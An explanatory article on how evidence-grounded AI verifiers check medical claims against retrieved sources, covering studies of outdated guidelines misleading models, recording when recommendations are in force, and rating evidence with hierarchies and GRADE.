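# What an evidence-grounded AI verifier should do when its sources conflict or go out of date

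## How an evidence-grounded verifier works

An evidence-grounded verifier is an AI system that judges whether a claim or a chain of reasoning is correct by comparing it with documents it retrieves. The text it checks usually comes from another AI system, most often a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write answers to questions. These models write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers without specialist knowledge often cannot spot the errors.

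Some verifiers need no documents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the exact verifiers, and also describes learned verifiers (models trained to score answers) and hybrids of the two. A computer program either passes its tests or fails them, but no such test exists for whether an 80-year-old should take a particular drug. That answer has to be checked against published literature, which contains disagreements, old advice and weak studies. Medicine is a good field for studying what a verifier should do with imperfect sources, because it has formal methods for rating evidence and a long record of abandoning practices after better studies found no benefit.

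### What verifiers are for

The most obvious use is to check an answer before a person sees it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a system in which one model drafts an answer from memory and a cheaper model checks each claim against the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. The first model then rewrites any claims the checker refuted.

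A verifier can also choose among several answers to the same question. For example, if a language model is asked a question 32 times, its answers will vary, and the verifier can pick one. A simpler alternative is a majority vote, which needs no extra model calls.

Researchers also use verifiers to score models. A page of free-text medical advice is harder to mark than a multiple-choice exam, so the verifier checks it claim by claim.

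The last use of a verifier is to supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a medical model trained partly on the verdicts of a verifier that searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources. Claims that the verifier labelled refuted or uncertain lowered the reward. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier less directly, to check invented variations on a patient's case against guidelines and drug labels. The verdicts help to train the model that writes the variations. A mistaken reward repeated over thousands of examples changes what the model later tells all its users, so it affects more people than a mistaken verdict on a single answer.

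### The documents and the answer key

A verifier's retrieval corpus is the collection of documents it can search. In medicine, it may include randomized trials, systematic reviews, clinical guidelines, textbooks and reference articles. A randomized trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only by treatment and luck. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method, assesses how well each was done and often pools their results. In a clinical guideline, a professional or public body recommends how to treat or test for a condition. Guideline writers ideally work from systematic reviews, and many rate their confidence in the evidence with a method called GRADE. Textbooks and reference articles summarise all of this, with some delay.

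An answer key is the set of reference answers people use to score or train a model or a verifier. It only records what somebody believed was correct when they wrote it, though it is easily mistaken for evidence.

### One check from start to finish

Dorvane is an invented drug used here as an example. A question about an 80-year-old patient gets the answer, "She should take half the standard dose of dorvane and have a kidney test every year."

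The verifier first splits the answer into claims it can check one at a time, here one about the dose and one about the test. Splitting can lose information. If the dose claim comes out as "patients should take half the standard dose", it no longer mentions her age, and a true statement becomes false. *MedSNIP* (2026) therefore compares verifying the bare claim with verifying it when the checker also sees the original question and full answer, which it uses only to recover lost context.

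Next, the verifier writes a search query, perhaps "dorvane dose over 75", and a search engine returns the passages closest to it in meaning. Masimov and colleagues retrieved five passages per claim. This kind of search doesn't check whether a passage is valid, so a withdrawn guideline on dorvane would match the query about as well as its replacement.

The verifier then reads the claim beside the passages and returns a verdict. The cardiology system's possible verdicts are supported, refuted and unverifiable, and its instructions limit the checker to those passages. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) adds an "ambiguous" label for passages that conflict, and notes that such conflict is common in medicine. Some verifiers can also search again. The one in *MedSNIP* does so, for up to five rounds, whenever it abstains or its confidence falls below a threshold.

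When the text is a chain of reasoning, the verifier checks each step instead of each claim. A step may contain an inference as well as a fact, so the verifier has to judge both whether the conclusion follows and whether the sources agree with it.

### Med-PRM: a score for each step

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a medical process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning. Training one requires many steps labelled right or wrong, and having doctors label them is expensive. The usual shortcut is to let a model continue the reasoning several times from a given step and see how often it reaches the correct answer. Yun and colleagues object that this penalises sound early steps whenever the model makes a mistake later.

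A larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each reasoning step 1 or 0, using the question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer from the key. The labelling cost about $20 in total. The model was also instructed to give a 0 to any explanation that did not match the correct answer. Each label therefore depends on both the documents and the key, and a step that contradicts the key fails even if the documents support it, which is harmless only while the key is right.

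To check the labels, a physician and two senior medical students annotated 180 steps. The correlation between Gemini's labels and theirs was 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For the continuation method, the correlation on hard questions was only 0.31 to 0.34. Gemini's results are encouraging, though the 180 steps came from just six questions.

Yun and colleagues then trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to reproduce the labels from the question, documents and reasoning, without the key. Retrieval happens once per question, using the question and the full written reasoning as the query. The search takes 100 documents from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a rare-disease corpus and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. A second model keeps the best 32, and the verifier receives as many of those as fit into roughly two thousand words.

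Each step *i* gets a score *r<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, the model's probability that the step is correct. The score of a trace with *K* steps is its lowest step score:

*r<sub>S</sub>* = min(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, …, *r<sub>K</sub>*)

One bad step is therefore enough for the whole trace to fail. In one example, about excess fluid around a fetus, the first four steps were sound, but the fifth attributed the excess to a blockage in the fetal urethra. A retrieved document linked that blockage to too little fluid, and the scores dropped sharply from that step onward.

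On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.79% on single attempts. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 74.86%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 78.24%, so voting alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement.

### Med-TIV: search, read, search again

Med-PRM retrieves evidence only once, before it scores any steps, so it gets no further evidence if the fifth step raises a point that the search did not cover. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-TIV, a verifier without that limit. Med-TIV writes some analysis, issues a query, reads the top three results and continues, searching as many times as it needs. It then gives a single verdict on the whole trace, 1 if the reasoning has no errors and 0 if it has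 any.

In Med-TIV's worked example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. The trace attributed the ringing to a class of drugs called taxanes and chose its answer accordingly. Med-TIV identified cisplatin as the usual drug for this cancer, searched for its side effects, found hearing damage among them and gave the trace a 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier by reinforcement learning in two rounds, each with 20,000 items split evenly between correct and incorrect traces. Each item has a question, a trace and a single label for the whole trace, all from the Med-PRM dataset, whose step labels they deliberately left out. The verifier attempts each item several times and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label and its output follows the required format. Before training, they filtered out items on which every attempt earned the same reward, because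 the verifier can't learn from them. Zhang and colleagues describe the trace labels as human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues report human annotation only for their 180 steps, so the trace labels probably come from comparing final answers with the exam's key.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, answered 60.96% of MedQA questions correctly with one attempt each. With up to 32 attempts and a majority vote among the traces that Med-TIV passed, it reached 75.26%. A majority vote with no verifier reached 66.38%, so about 5 points of the 14-point gain came from voting and 9 from Med-TIV. Med-PRM, tested in the same role with the same corpus, reached 69.99%.

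To measure how much search helps, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes a component to see how the results change. With Qwen2.5-7B producing the answers, training alone gave 69.60% and adding search gave 70.54%. With a medical model, AlphaMed-7B, the scores were 76.12% and 77.14%. The 70.54% does not match the headline 75.26%, presumably because the two experiments ran under different conditions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. At face value, search added about one percentage point, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' claim that retrieval is essential for borderline cases that depend on knowledge. But MedQA is probably a poor test of the benefit, because licensing exams test settled knowledge, much of which a language model has already absorbed. Search should matter more where advice has changed since the model was trained, and MedQA does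 not measure that.

Repeated searching helps only if the corpus contains the relevant evidence, such as a new guideline. Med-TIV searches about 24 million snippets from medical textbooks and from the abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Zhang and colleagues warn that this corpus may lack recent findings, information on rare diseases and regional guidelines.

### Two kinds of error, three kinds of source problem

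A verifier can make a false rejection, marking correct reasoning as wrong, or a false acceptance, marking wrong reasoning as correct. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each occurs. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on physician-reviewed medical reasoning with planted errors. The public version of Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, caught 79.0% and accepted 74.3%. The benchmark's task, as the paper defines it, supplies a question and a chain of reasoning. If Med-PRM ran without the documents it normally uses, the test may understate its performance.

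A verifier this strict can still be useful for choosing among 64 answers, where only the ranking matters. It would be nearly useless for deciding which reasoning to accept, because it would reject most of the good reasoning along with the bad.

The cardiology system makes the same two errors in a working pipeline. The verifier refuted 606 claims on its first pass, and a manual audit found that 284 of them were wrong and 235 agreed with the guidelines. A clinician also reviewed a sample of 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From that sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Although this rate is low, it implies about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the system accepted.

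Some of these errors start with the sources. Two sources may conflict even though both are current and reasonably sound. A source may be out of date because a newer version or better evidence has superseded it. Or it may be of low quality, too small or too poorly designed to support the claim it is cited for. These problems overlap in practice. For example, a verifier that ignores dates will mistake a difference between an old guideline and its replacement for a conflict between current sources.

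Any of the three can produce either error. Suppose half the standard dose of dorvane is right for people over 75. One model correctly answers "half dose", and another wrongly answers "full dose".

| Source problem | What the search returns | Verdict on "half dose" (correct) | Verdict on "full dose" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two current guidelines, one with the half dose and one with the full dose | False rejection, if one contradicting passage is enough to refute | False acceptance, if one supporting passage is enough to pass |
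| Out of date | A 2018 guideline with the full dose for all adults; the 2025 revision is not in the corpus | False rejection, because the old text contradicts the answer | False acceptance, because the old text matches the answer |
| Low quality | A report on eleven patients over 75 who took the full dose without trouble | False rejection, if the verifier treats the report as proof | False acceptance, for the same reason |

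In the audit of the cardiology system, 50 of the refuted claims were correct according to a source outside the corpus, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. Better handling of sources could help with those, but it would do little for the 235 claims where the guideline was sound and the verifier misapplied it. The 37 are hard to classify because whether the verifier was wrong to reject them depends on which edition was in force.

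## Checking whether a source still applies

A well-made source can still be the wrong one to check a claim against. The 2018 guideline on dorvane, the invented drug, is good evidence on whether a doctor prescribed correctly in 2021, but poor evidence on what an 80-year-old should take today, because the 2025 revision has replaced it. Reading the passage more closely won't help, since the wording is the same in both cases. The verifier has to know what date the question concerns, when the recommendation was in force, and whether it covered the patient's country and people like the patient. This check comes first because there is no point in rating or combining documents that don't apply.

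### What there is to look up

The publication date is the easiest date to find, but it can mislead. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a Korean medical society's obesity guidelines as an example of changing advice. The society's 2018 guideline appeared in a journal in 2019, its 2022 update in 2023 and its 2024 guideline in 2025. A verifier that relied on journal dates would date each version a year late. Systematic reviews also have a search date, the day the reviewers last looked for studies, which is often more than a year before publication.

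The verifier needs each recommendation's validity interval, the period during which it was in force. The issuer's website usually gives the start date but seldom the end date, because nobody knows it when the guideline comes out. The end date normally has to come from the replacement guideline. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical rules, stores an effective-from date, the source's web address and the exact sentence behind the answer with each question. An automated check fetches each page again and looks for that sentence. A verifier could do the same for its corpus, though the check would miss a replacement that the issuer put on a different page.

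A source is superseded when its issuer replaces or withdraws it, or when a later version overtakes it. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, gives every version of a review the same topic number, which makes its updates easy to trace. Guidelines have no such number, so Guan and colleagues had a language model check each guideline for references to earlier ones by the same organisation on the same topic, then searched similar articles for any it had missed. They assembled 3,411 chains of versions from about 23,000 papers. Even a correct chain can mislead, because a newer version may replace only part of an older one. The title of the 2022 Korean guideline covers obesity treatment in general, while the 2024 title covers only diagnosis and drug treatment, so some of the older advice may still apply.

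A source's jurisdiction is usually clear from its issuer. The population it applies to appears in the scope statement or in the recommendation itself, and a search engine that returns fragments can easily leave it out.

A retracted trial is unreliable evidence for any date, unlike a superseded guideline, which was the right source in its time. PubMed labels retracted papers, and the Retraction Watch Database, which Crossref distributes free, lists retractions by the paper's permanent identifier. The verifier has to look this up when the question arrives, because a stored abstract won't show a later retraction notice. It should also check the trials inside a review, since the pooled result may depend on a retracted one. Withdrawal of a Cochrane review is a weaker sign of unreliability, because Cochrane withdraws reviews for editorial or procedural reasons, which need not mean that the conclusions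 were wrong. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted 211 withdrawn reviews, 2.5% of the total.

The experiments on outdated evidence described below used changed guidance and updated reviews, not retracted papers, so they don't measure how often language models rely on retracted work. The danger is probably similar, because a model may have been trained on a paper before the journal retracted it, and a retrieved passage without its retraction notice looks like any other evidence.

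### How fast reviews and guidelines age

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, looking for signals that each needed an update. A signal could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least half in the size of an effect, or new information on benefit or harm that would affect clinical decisions. The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of reviews had one within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published. Only 4% had a signal within a year of the end of their literature search, so much of the early ageing happened between the search and publication. Reviews on cardiovascular topics aged fastest.

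Guideline recommendations go out of date at a broadly similar pace. In a random sample of 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. A recommendation counted as valid if no new study had appeared that might trigger an update, but the clinical experts and the methodologist agreed poorly on which studies might do so. Of the 25 recommendations that needed updating, new evidence changed the direction of only one.

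Sources go out of date at very different rates in different fields, which an average doesn't show. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites a median life of 60 months for ordinary guidelines from NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England. The study followed 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations that NICE monitored continuously and revised as new evidence appeared. These lasted a median of 739 days (about 24 months), and the ones about drugs lasted only 335 days (about 11 months). Some of the revisions only tidied the wording, and few subjects change as fast as medicine in a pandemic.

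Issuers can be slow to act on new evidence. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* identified 15 reviews for which new trials appeared within a year of publication, yet the median time to update them was 25 months. Old guidelines also stay easy to find. *Finding a needle in a haystack* searched for guidelines on psychological care in cancer and excluded them most often because they had not been revised in ten years.

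An old document can still be right, though. Li and colleagues found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated, and they note that in many cases there may have been no important new study to add. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* cites earlier work in which only 3% to 9% of Cochrane updates changed the results and conclusions. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) report a much higher rate, with the verdict changing for 512 (a third) of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. They looked at all versions of a review and counted a move from "not enough information" to "supported" as a change, which probably explains part of the difference.

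These rates are useful for deciding how often to re-check a source, but they are a poor reason to reject one. Based on the Spanish figures, a verifier that discarded every recommendation after three years would throw out about four sound ones for each outdated one.

### Stale-document poisoning

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested what happens when a model that knows the current answer is shown an old document. It collected 317 reversals, cases where official sources once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 100 are in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in online platform policies and 60 in software. The medical reversals include the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, and the legal ones include a 2024 US Supreme Court decision that ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

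The model first answers each question with no document. Ahmed and colleagues keep the questions it gets right, call that set *E*, and ask them again with one outdated statement in the prompt. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (questions in *E* that the model now gets wrong) / (all questions in *E*)

The rate excludes questions the model missed at the start, so it measures only the harm the document caused. GPT-4o sorted the answers into current, superseded and unclear, and matched human labels on 185 of 200. Unclear answers count as wrong.

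In the neutral version, the prompt gave a year and a recommended action but no instruction on how to use them. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models to follow the dated documentation wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

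Those are small models tested on only about 50 questions each, but larger models did no better. With the same instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B lost 47 of 55. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost a smaller share in the other fields, with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

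The higher figures partly measure how well the models followed instructions, since they were told to prefer the documents, which were one-line statements with no sign that anything had replaced them. The neutral figures are better evidence of poor judgement. But people who build verifiers often give this kind of instruction. The cardiology system of Masimov and colleagues, for instance, limits its checker to the retrieved passages. For a verifier like that, the test that produced the higher figures is more realistic.

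Telling the verifier to ignore documents would not solve the problem. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models a current statement instead of an outdated one, the models correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions they had missed. Models relying on memory alone are weakest where advice has changed recently. In a separate test, all 12 models scored lower on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 97% to 61%. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty.

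Asking the model whether a document is out of date is probably not enough. When Ahmed and colleagues tried this with the two small models, Qwen labelled 76 of 87 outdated medical statements "uncertain" and only one "superseded". Llama labelled all 87 "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Flagging a statement also had little effect on the models' answers. In cases where the model had flagged the statement and could answer the question unaided, Qwen still failed on 36 of 49 and Llama on 35 of 53. The judgement and the answer came from separate prompts, but the result suggests that a doubtful passage should be removed before the model gives its verdict.

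### One document, two dates

The first experiment changed both the document's content and its age. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. They kept the old statement, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the date on which the question was asked, using one date before the recommendation ended and one after. A model that handles this properly picks the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

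If *R* is the share of questions on which the model picks the old answer, the applicability gap is

*G* = *R*(still in force) − *R*(superseded)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose answers don't depend on the date scores 0. Some prompts gave only the dates, while others also gave the date the recommendation stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
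|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made 6 of the 50 switches. With the end date it made all 50.

The results in the first column are less bad than they look, because a document dated 2018 and a question dated 2026 don't show that anything has replaced the document. The model would have to remember the replacement. When the end date is given, the model only has to compare two dates. Experiments on the models' internals support this explanation. In the two large models, the components that were responsible for the effect also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with number thresholds unrelated to time.

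The hard part for a verifier is finding and storing the end date. A few lines of code can then make the comparison before the model reads anything, so the smaller models, which scored poorly, don't have to make it.

### Ranking by date

Most corpora have publication dates and no end dates, so Ahmed and colleagues also tested a cheaper remedy. Their re-ranker takes the four passages closest in meaning to the question and scores each one:

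score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × (1 if the text has explicit wording about supersession, otherwise 0)

Recency is the document's year, rescaled from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. The index held one current document and two outdated ones for each question.

With correct dates, re-ranking cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but between 53% and 61% of correct answers were still overturned. A likely reason is that the recency scale covers the whole index, so the few years between a guideline and its replacement barely change the score. When dates were missing, re-ranking made little difference and in one case was slightly harmful. When dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any field, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

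### Applying the new version in full

Even with the old document removed, the verifier still has to apply the new one correctly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave each of 14 models the earlier recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 then graded each model's recommendation on whether it recognised the change, was clinically correct, and applied the revision in full, with every condition that mattered.

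The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, gave a clinically correct answer for 91.6% and fully applied 77.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which fully applied the fewest, scored 87.4%, 74.0% and 50.7% on the same three measures. Larger models did better on most measures, but within each model family they did not have a significantly smaller gap between recognising a change and applying it.

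Most of this gap has causes other than outdated advice. When Zeng and colleagues analysed one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail, 41.5% of its responses did not fully apply the revision, but only 5.9% retained outdated content. Other common faults were omitting a condition and misstating the strength of the recommendation. "Fully applied" is also a strict standard. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses, chosen to include more failures than usual, and found that 144 applied the revision incompletely. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect.

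Outdated content appeared most often when the revision adjusted an existing recommendation. It was in 10.7% of responses when the strength or certainty of the advice had changed and 10.6% when the advice had been extended to more patients, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. Prompting the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but did not significantly change how often responses fully applied the revision. A verifier would probably do better to check a recommendation's population, dose and strength separately, because a claim can match the new guideline in general and still include an outdated condition.

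### Old rules, foreign rules and search

Three other tests show what models fall back on when they have no document, and how much searching helps.

Vladika and colleagues turned the 512 Cochrane questions with changed verdicts into a test called MedChangeQA. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review concluded that better studies were needed, and the 2019 review found that the drugs may help, though perhaps only slightly. Eight models answered without documents, choosing between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Between 32% and 41% of their answers gave the outdated verdict. Random guessing among three labels would produce that verdict a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the models relied on old knowledge. The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues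 read a large number of them and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong label. Older reviews also appeared more often in the training data of the one model whose data is fully public.

Guan and colleagues used their chains of guidelines to build TempoMed-Bench, a test with 721 multiple-choice questions about current and past versions. A verifier needs past versions to check whether an earlier treatment decision was right at the time. GPT-5 correctly answered 79.7% of questions about current guidelines and 37.7% of those about past ones. Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new statements for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right year in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

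Giving the models search tools had mixed results. With the ToolUniverse tools, GPT-5's score rose to 85.3% on current guidelines and 51.9% on historical ones. With the research agent Biomni, its historical score rose to 43.6% but its current score fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1 gained less than four points at best. In one failure that Guan and colleagues present as typical, the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. They blame the conflict between sources, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing the extra documents.

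AusClinBench's results on search are more encouraging. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions on Australian rules, including those on subsidised drugs, vaccination and billing. Without documents to consult, 28 models scored between 51.5% and 92.7%. When the prompt included the exact rule, every model got at least 90% right on the questions that allowed a fair comparison, so most failures came from not knowing the rule.

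Epstein looked into the causes of wrong answers from the ten models tested in July 2026, but could classify only 153 of 571. Of those, 66% gave an older Australian rule, 22% another country's rule, and 12% a value that no rule contained. All 28 models got a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults wrong, 25 of them by giving the earlier Australian rule. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, 8 of the 28 gave an antibiotic dose from foreign guidance. Checking dates alone would miss errors from foreign guidance, because that guidance may be up to date.

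With live web search, the same ten models all improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. Epstein had written some questions so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, and had expected search to reduce accuracy on them, but it didn't. The results may differ from TempoMed-Bench's because Epstein asked about rules now in force, which official websites display, while half of Guan and colleagues' test concerned versions that have since been replaced.

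### From answering questions to checking answers

All of these studies tested models that answer questions, whereas a verifier judges someone else's answer, so the poisoning rates don't translate directly into false rejection rates. A claim that contradicts a passage might alert the verifier to a possible update, which would make it more robust than a model answering alone. On the other hand, the rates cover only questions that the model could already answer, and a verifier will often face questions that it can't.

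The tendency to defer to whatever document is in the prompt probably carries over to evidence-grounded verifiers, since their purpose is to follow the documents. The closest thing to direct evidence is the audit of the cardiology system, in which a few of the refuted claims followed a different edition of the guideline. Their share was much smaller than the poisoning rates, but the system searched only one issuer's guidelines, where old editions should cause fewer problems than in a large mixed corpus.

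### Why the newest source is not always the right one

Relying on the newest sources can improve a verifier's overall results but make its positive findings less trustworthy. Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025), in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking*, reproduce results from a system that answers health questions using published papers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 58.7 when it used only papers from 2020 onwards and 50.0 when it used everything since 1980. But its precision was highest, at 68.1, with papers from 2005 onwards, and fell to 59.7 with only those from 2020 onwards.

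A new document can contain old evidence. *The Utilization of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses in Stroke Guidelines* found that the oldest review a guideline cited was typically eight years older than the guideline. The introductions of research papers also mostly restate earlier findings, so a sentence from a 2025 paper may report a result from 2009. Deng and colleagues suggest following the citation back to the original study and using its date. This is slow when a sentence has several citations, and they cite a study in which 11% to 41% of references, depending on the field, did not support the statement they were attached to.

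A newer document also might not replace the older one. It may come from another country, cover different patients, or be a small study that no guideline body would act on. Even revisions often leave most of the earlier advice unchanged. The largest group of changes in ChronoEvo, 541 of 1,709, were added recommendations. The newest guideline is also the wrong source for a question about past care.

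A more recent publication date is still a good reason to investigate. If a search returns a newer guideline from the same issuer on the same topic, the verifier should find out whether it replaces the older recommendation before using either.

### A record for each source

This check needs only a short record, which should cover a single recommendation because a new edition may change one and leave the next as it was. The example below covers the Australian advice on how long to continue preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, an illness that can damage the heart. The details of the rule come from Epstein, whose answer key had contained the older version.

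| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Continue for at least 5 years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer |
| Issuer | RHDAustralia |
| Version | 3.4 |
| In force from | The 2020 edition; exact day still to be found |
| In force to | Open |
| Replaces | 10 years or until age 21 |
| Replaced by | Nothing, as of October 2026 |
| Retraction or withdrawal | Still current in October 2026 |
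| Jurisdiction | Australia |
| Population | People who have had acute rheumatic fever without heart disease |
| Last checked | October 2026 |

This source applies to a question about an Australian teenager in November 2026. It does not apply to a treatment decision made in 2018, for which the verifier needs the earlier edition. It also does not apply to a patient in another country, even if it is recent, because it is for a different jurisdiction.

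The last field matters because an empty "replaced by" entry may only mean that nobody has checked for a replacement. The verifier should consult the issuer again if the last check is too old for the subject, where the limit is perhaps a few months for a drug in a fast-moving field and a year or more for settled advice. If it can't, it should mark the source's status as unknown and shouldn't refute a claim based on that source alone.

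Keeping such records up to date will take some human work. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals, they captured only 39. The other 48 blocked the software or were unavailable.

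## Rating how much confidence the evidence deserves

The report on eleven patients who took full-dose dorvane could be current, cover the right patients and apply in the right jurisdiction, and still be weak evidence. Medicine has two main ways to separate strong evidence from weak. An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study, which is easy to program. GRADE rates all the evidence on one outcome together, which takes more judgement but leaves out less.

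### Evidence hierarchies

A typical hierarchy of evidence puts systematic reviews of randomized trials at the top, followed by single trials, observational studies, reports on a few patients and finally expert opinion. In an observational study, researchers don't assign treatments but either follow people who did and didn't get one, or start with people who did and didn't fall ill and look back at what they had been exposed to.

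Randomized trials rank above observational studies because they reduce confounding. People who get a treatment usually differ from people who don't in ways that can affect the outcome. For example, several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer. The actual cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee, and heavy smokers drank the most. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for ones they missed. Random assignment balances both kinds, apart from chance differences.

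The hierarchy's main defect is that it ranks study designs without considering how well researchers carried out a study or how closely it fits the question. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes nine trials of corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation, in people hospitalised with pneumonia. A hierarchy would rank the trials equally because all nine were randomized. Yet the drugs shortened the hospital stay by an average of 4.41 days in the six trials with weaker safeguards, and by 1.00 day in the three with better ones.

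A low-ranking study design can also give excellent evidence. One study of the records of more than 97,000 outpatients who had a colonoscopy found serious bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. The study had no comparison group, which puts it near the bottom of most evidence hierarchies. But people who haven't had a colonoscopy very rarely have either problem in a given month, so Guyatt and colleagues consider these figures as good as those from a rigorous trial.

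### How GRADE works

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Its users take one outcome at a time, pool the results of all the eligible studies and rate the certainty of that evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Its developers have published so many papers over 20 years that some of the guidance is out of date and poorly organised, as Guyatt (2025) acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. In response, they published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* papers in 2025.

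Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low certainty. Five reasons can lower the rating, each usually by one level and sometimes by two.

| Reason | The problem | When Core GRADE users rate down |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies may have distorted the results | Flawed studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result (suggested cut-offs are 55% or 65%) |
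| Inconsistency | The studies' results differ too much | No credible difference between groups of patients explains the disagreement |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question | The difference probably matters to the result |
| Imprecision | The studies had too few patients to pin down the effect | The range of plausible effects crosses a chosen threshold |
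| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results never appeared in print | There is good reason to suspect it, such as a set of small studies that all had industry funding |

Applying these takes more than counting flaws, because a flawed study's result can still be correct. If the better studies carry at least 35% to 45% of the weight, Core GRADE users compare their results with those of the weaker ones. If the results agree, users keep all the studies and don't lower the rating. In trials of colostrum (early breast milk) for premature babies, full feeding came 4.19 days sooner in the better studies and 3.47 days sooner in the weaker ones, so the reviewers pooled all the studies. If the results disagree, as in the pneumonia trials, users rely on the better studies and still don't lower the rating.

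The direction of a bias matters too. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who was taking it, which should have made them report more side effects in that group. The trials found no increase, so the flaw strengthens the conclusion that the drug is safe, and the reviewers did not lower their rating of the evidence.

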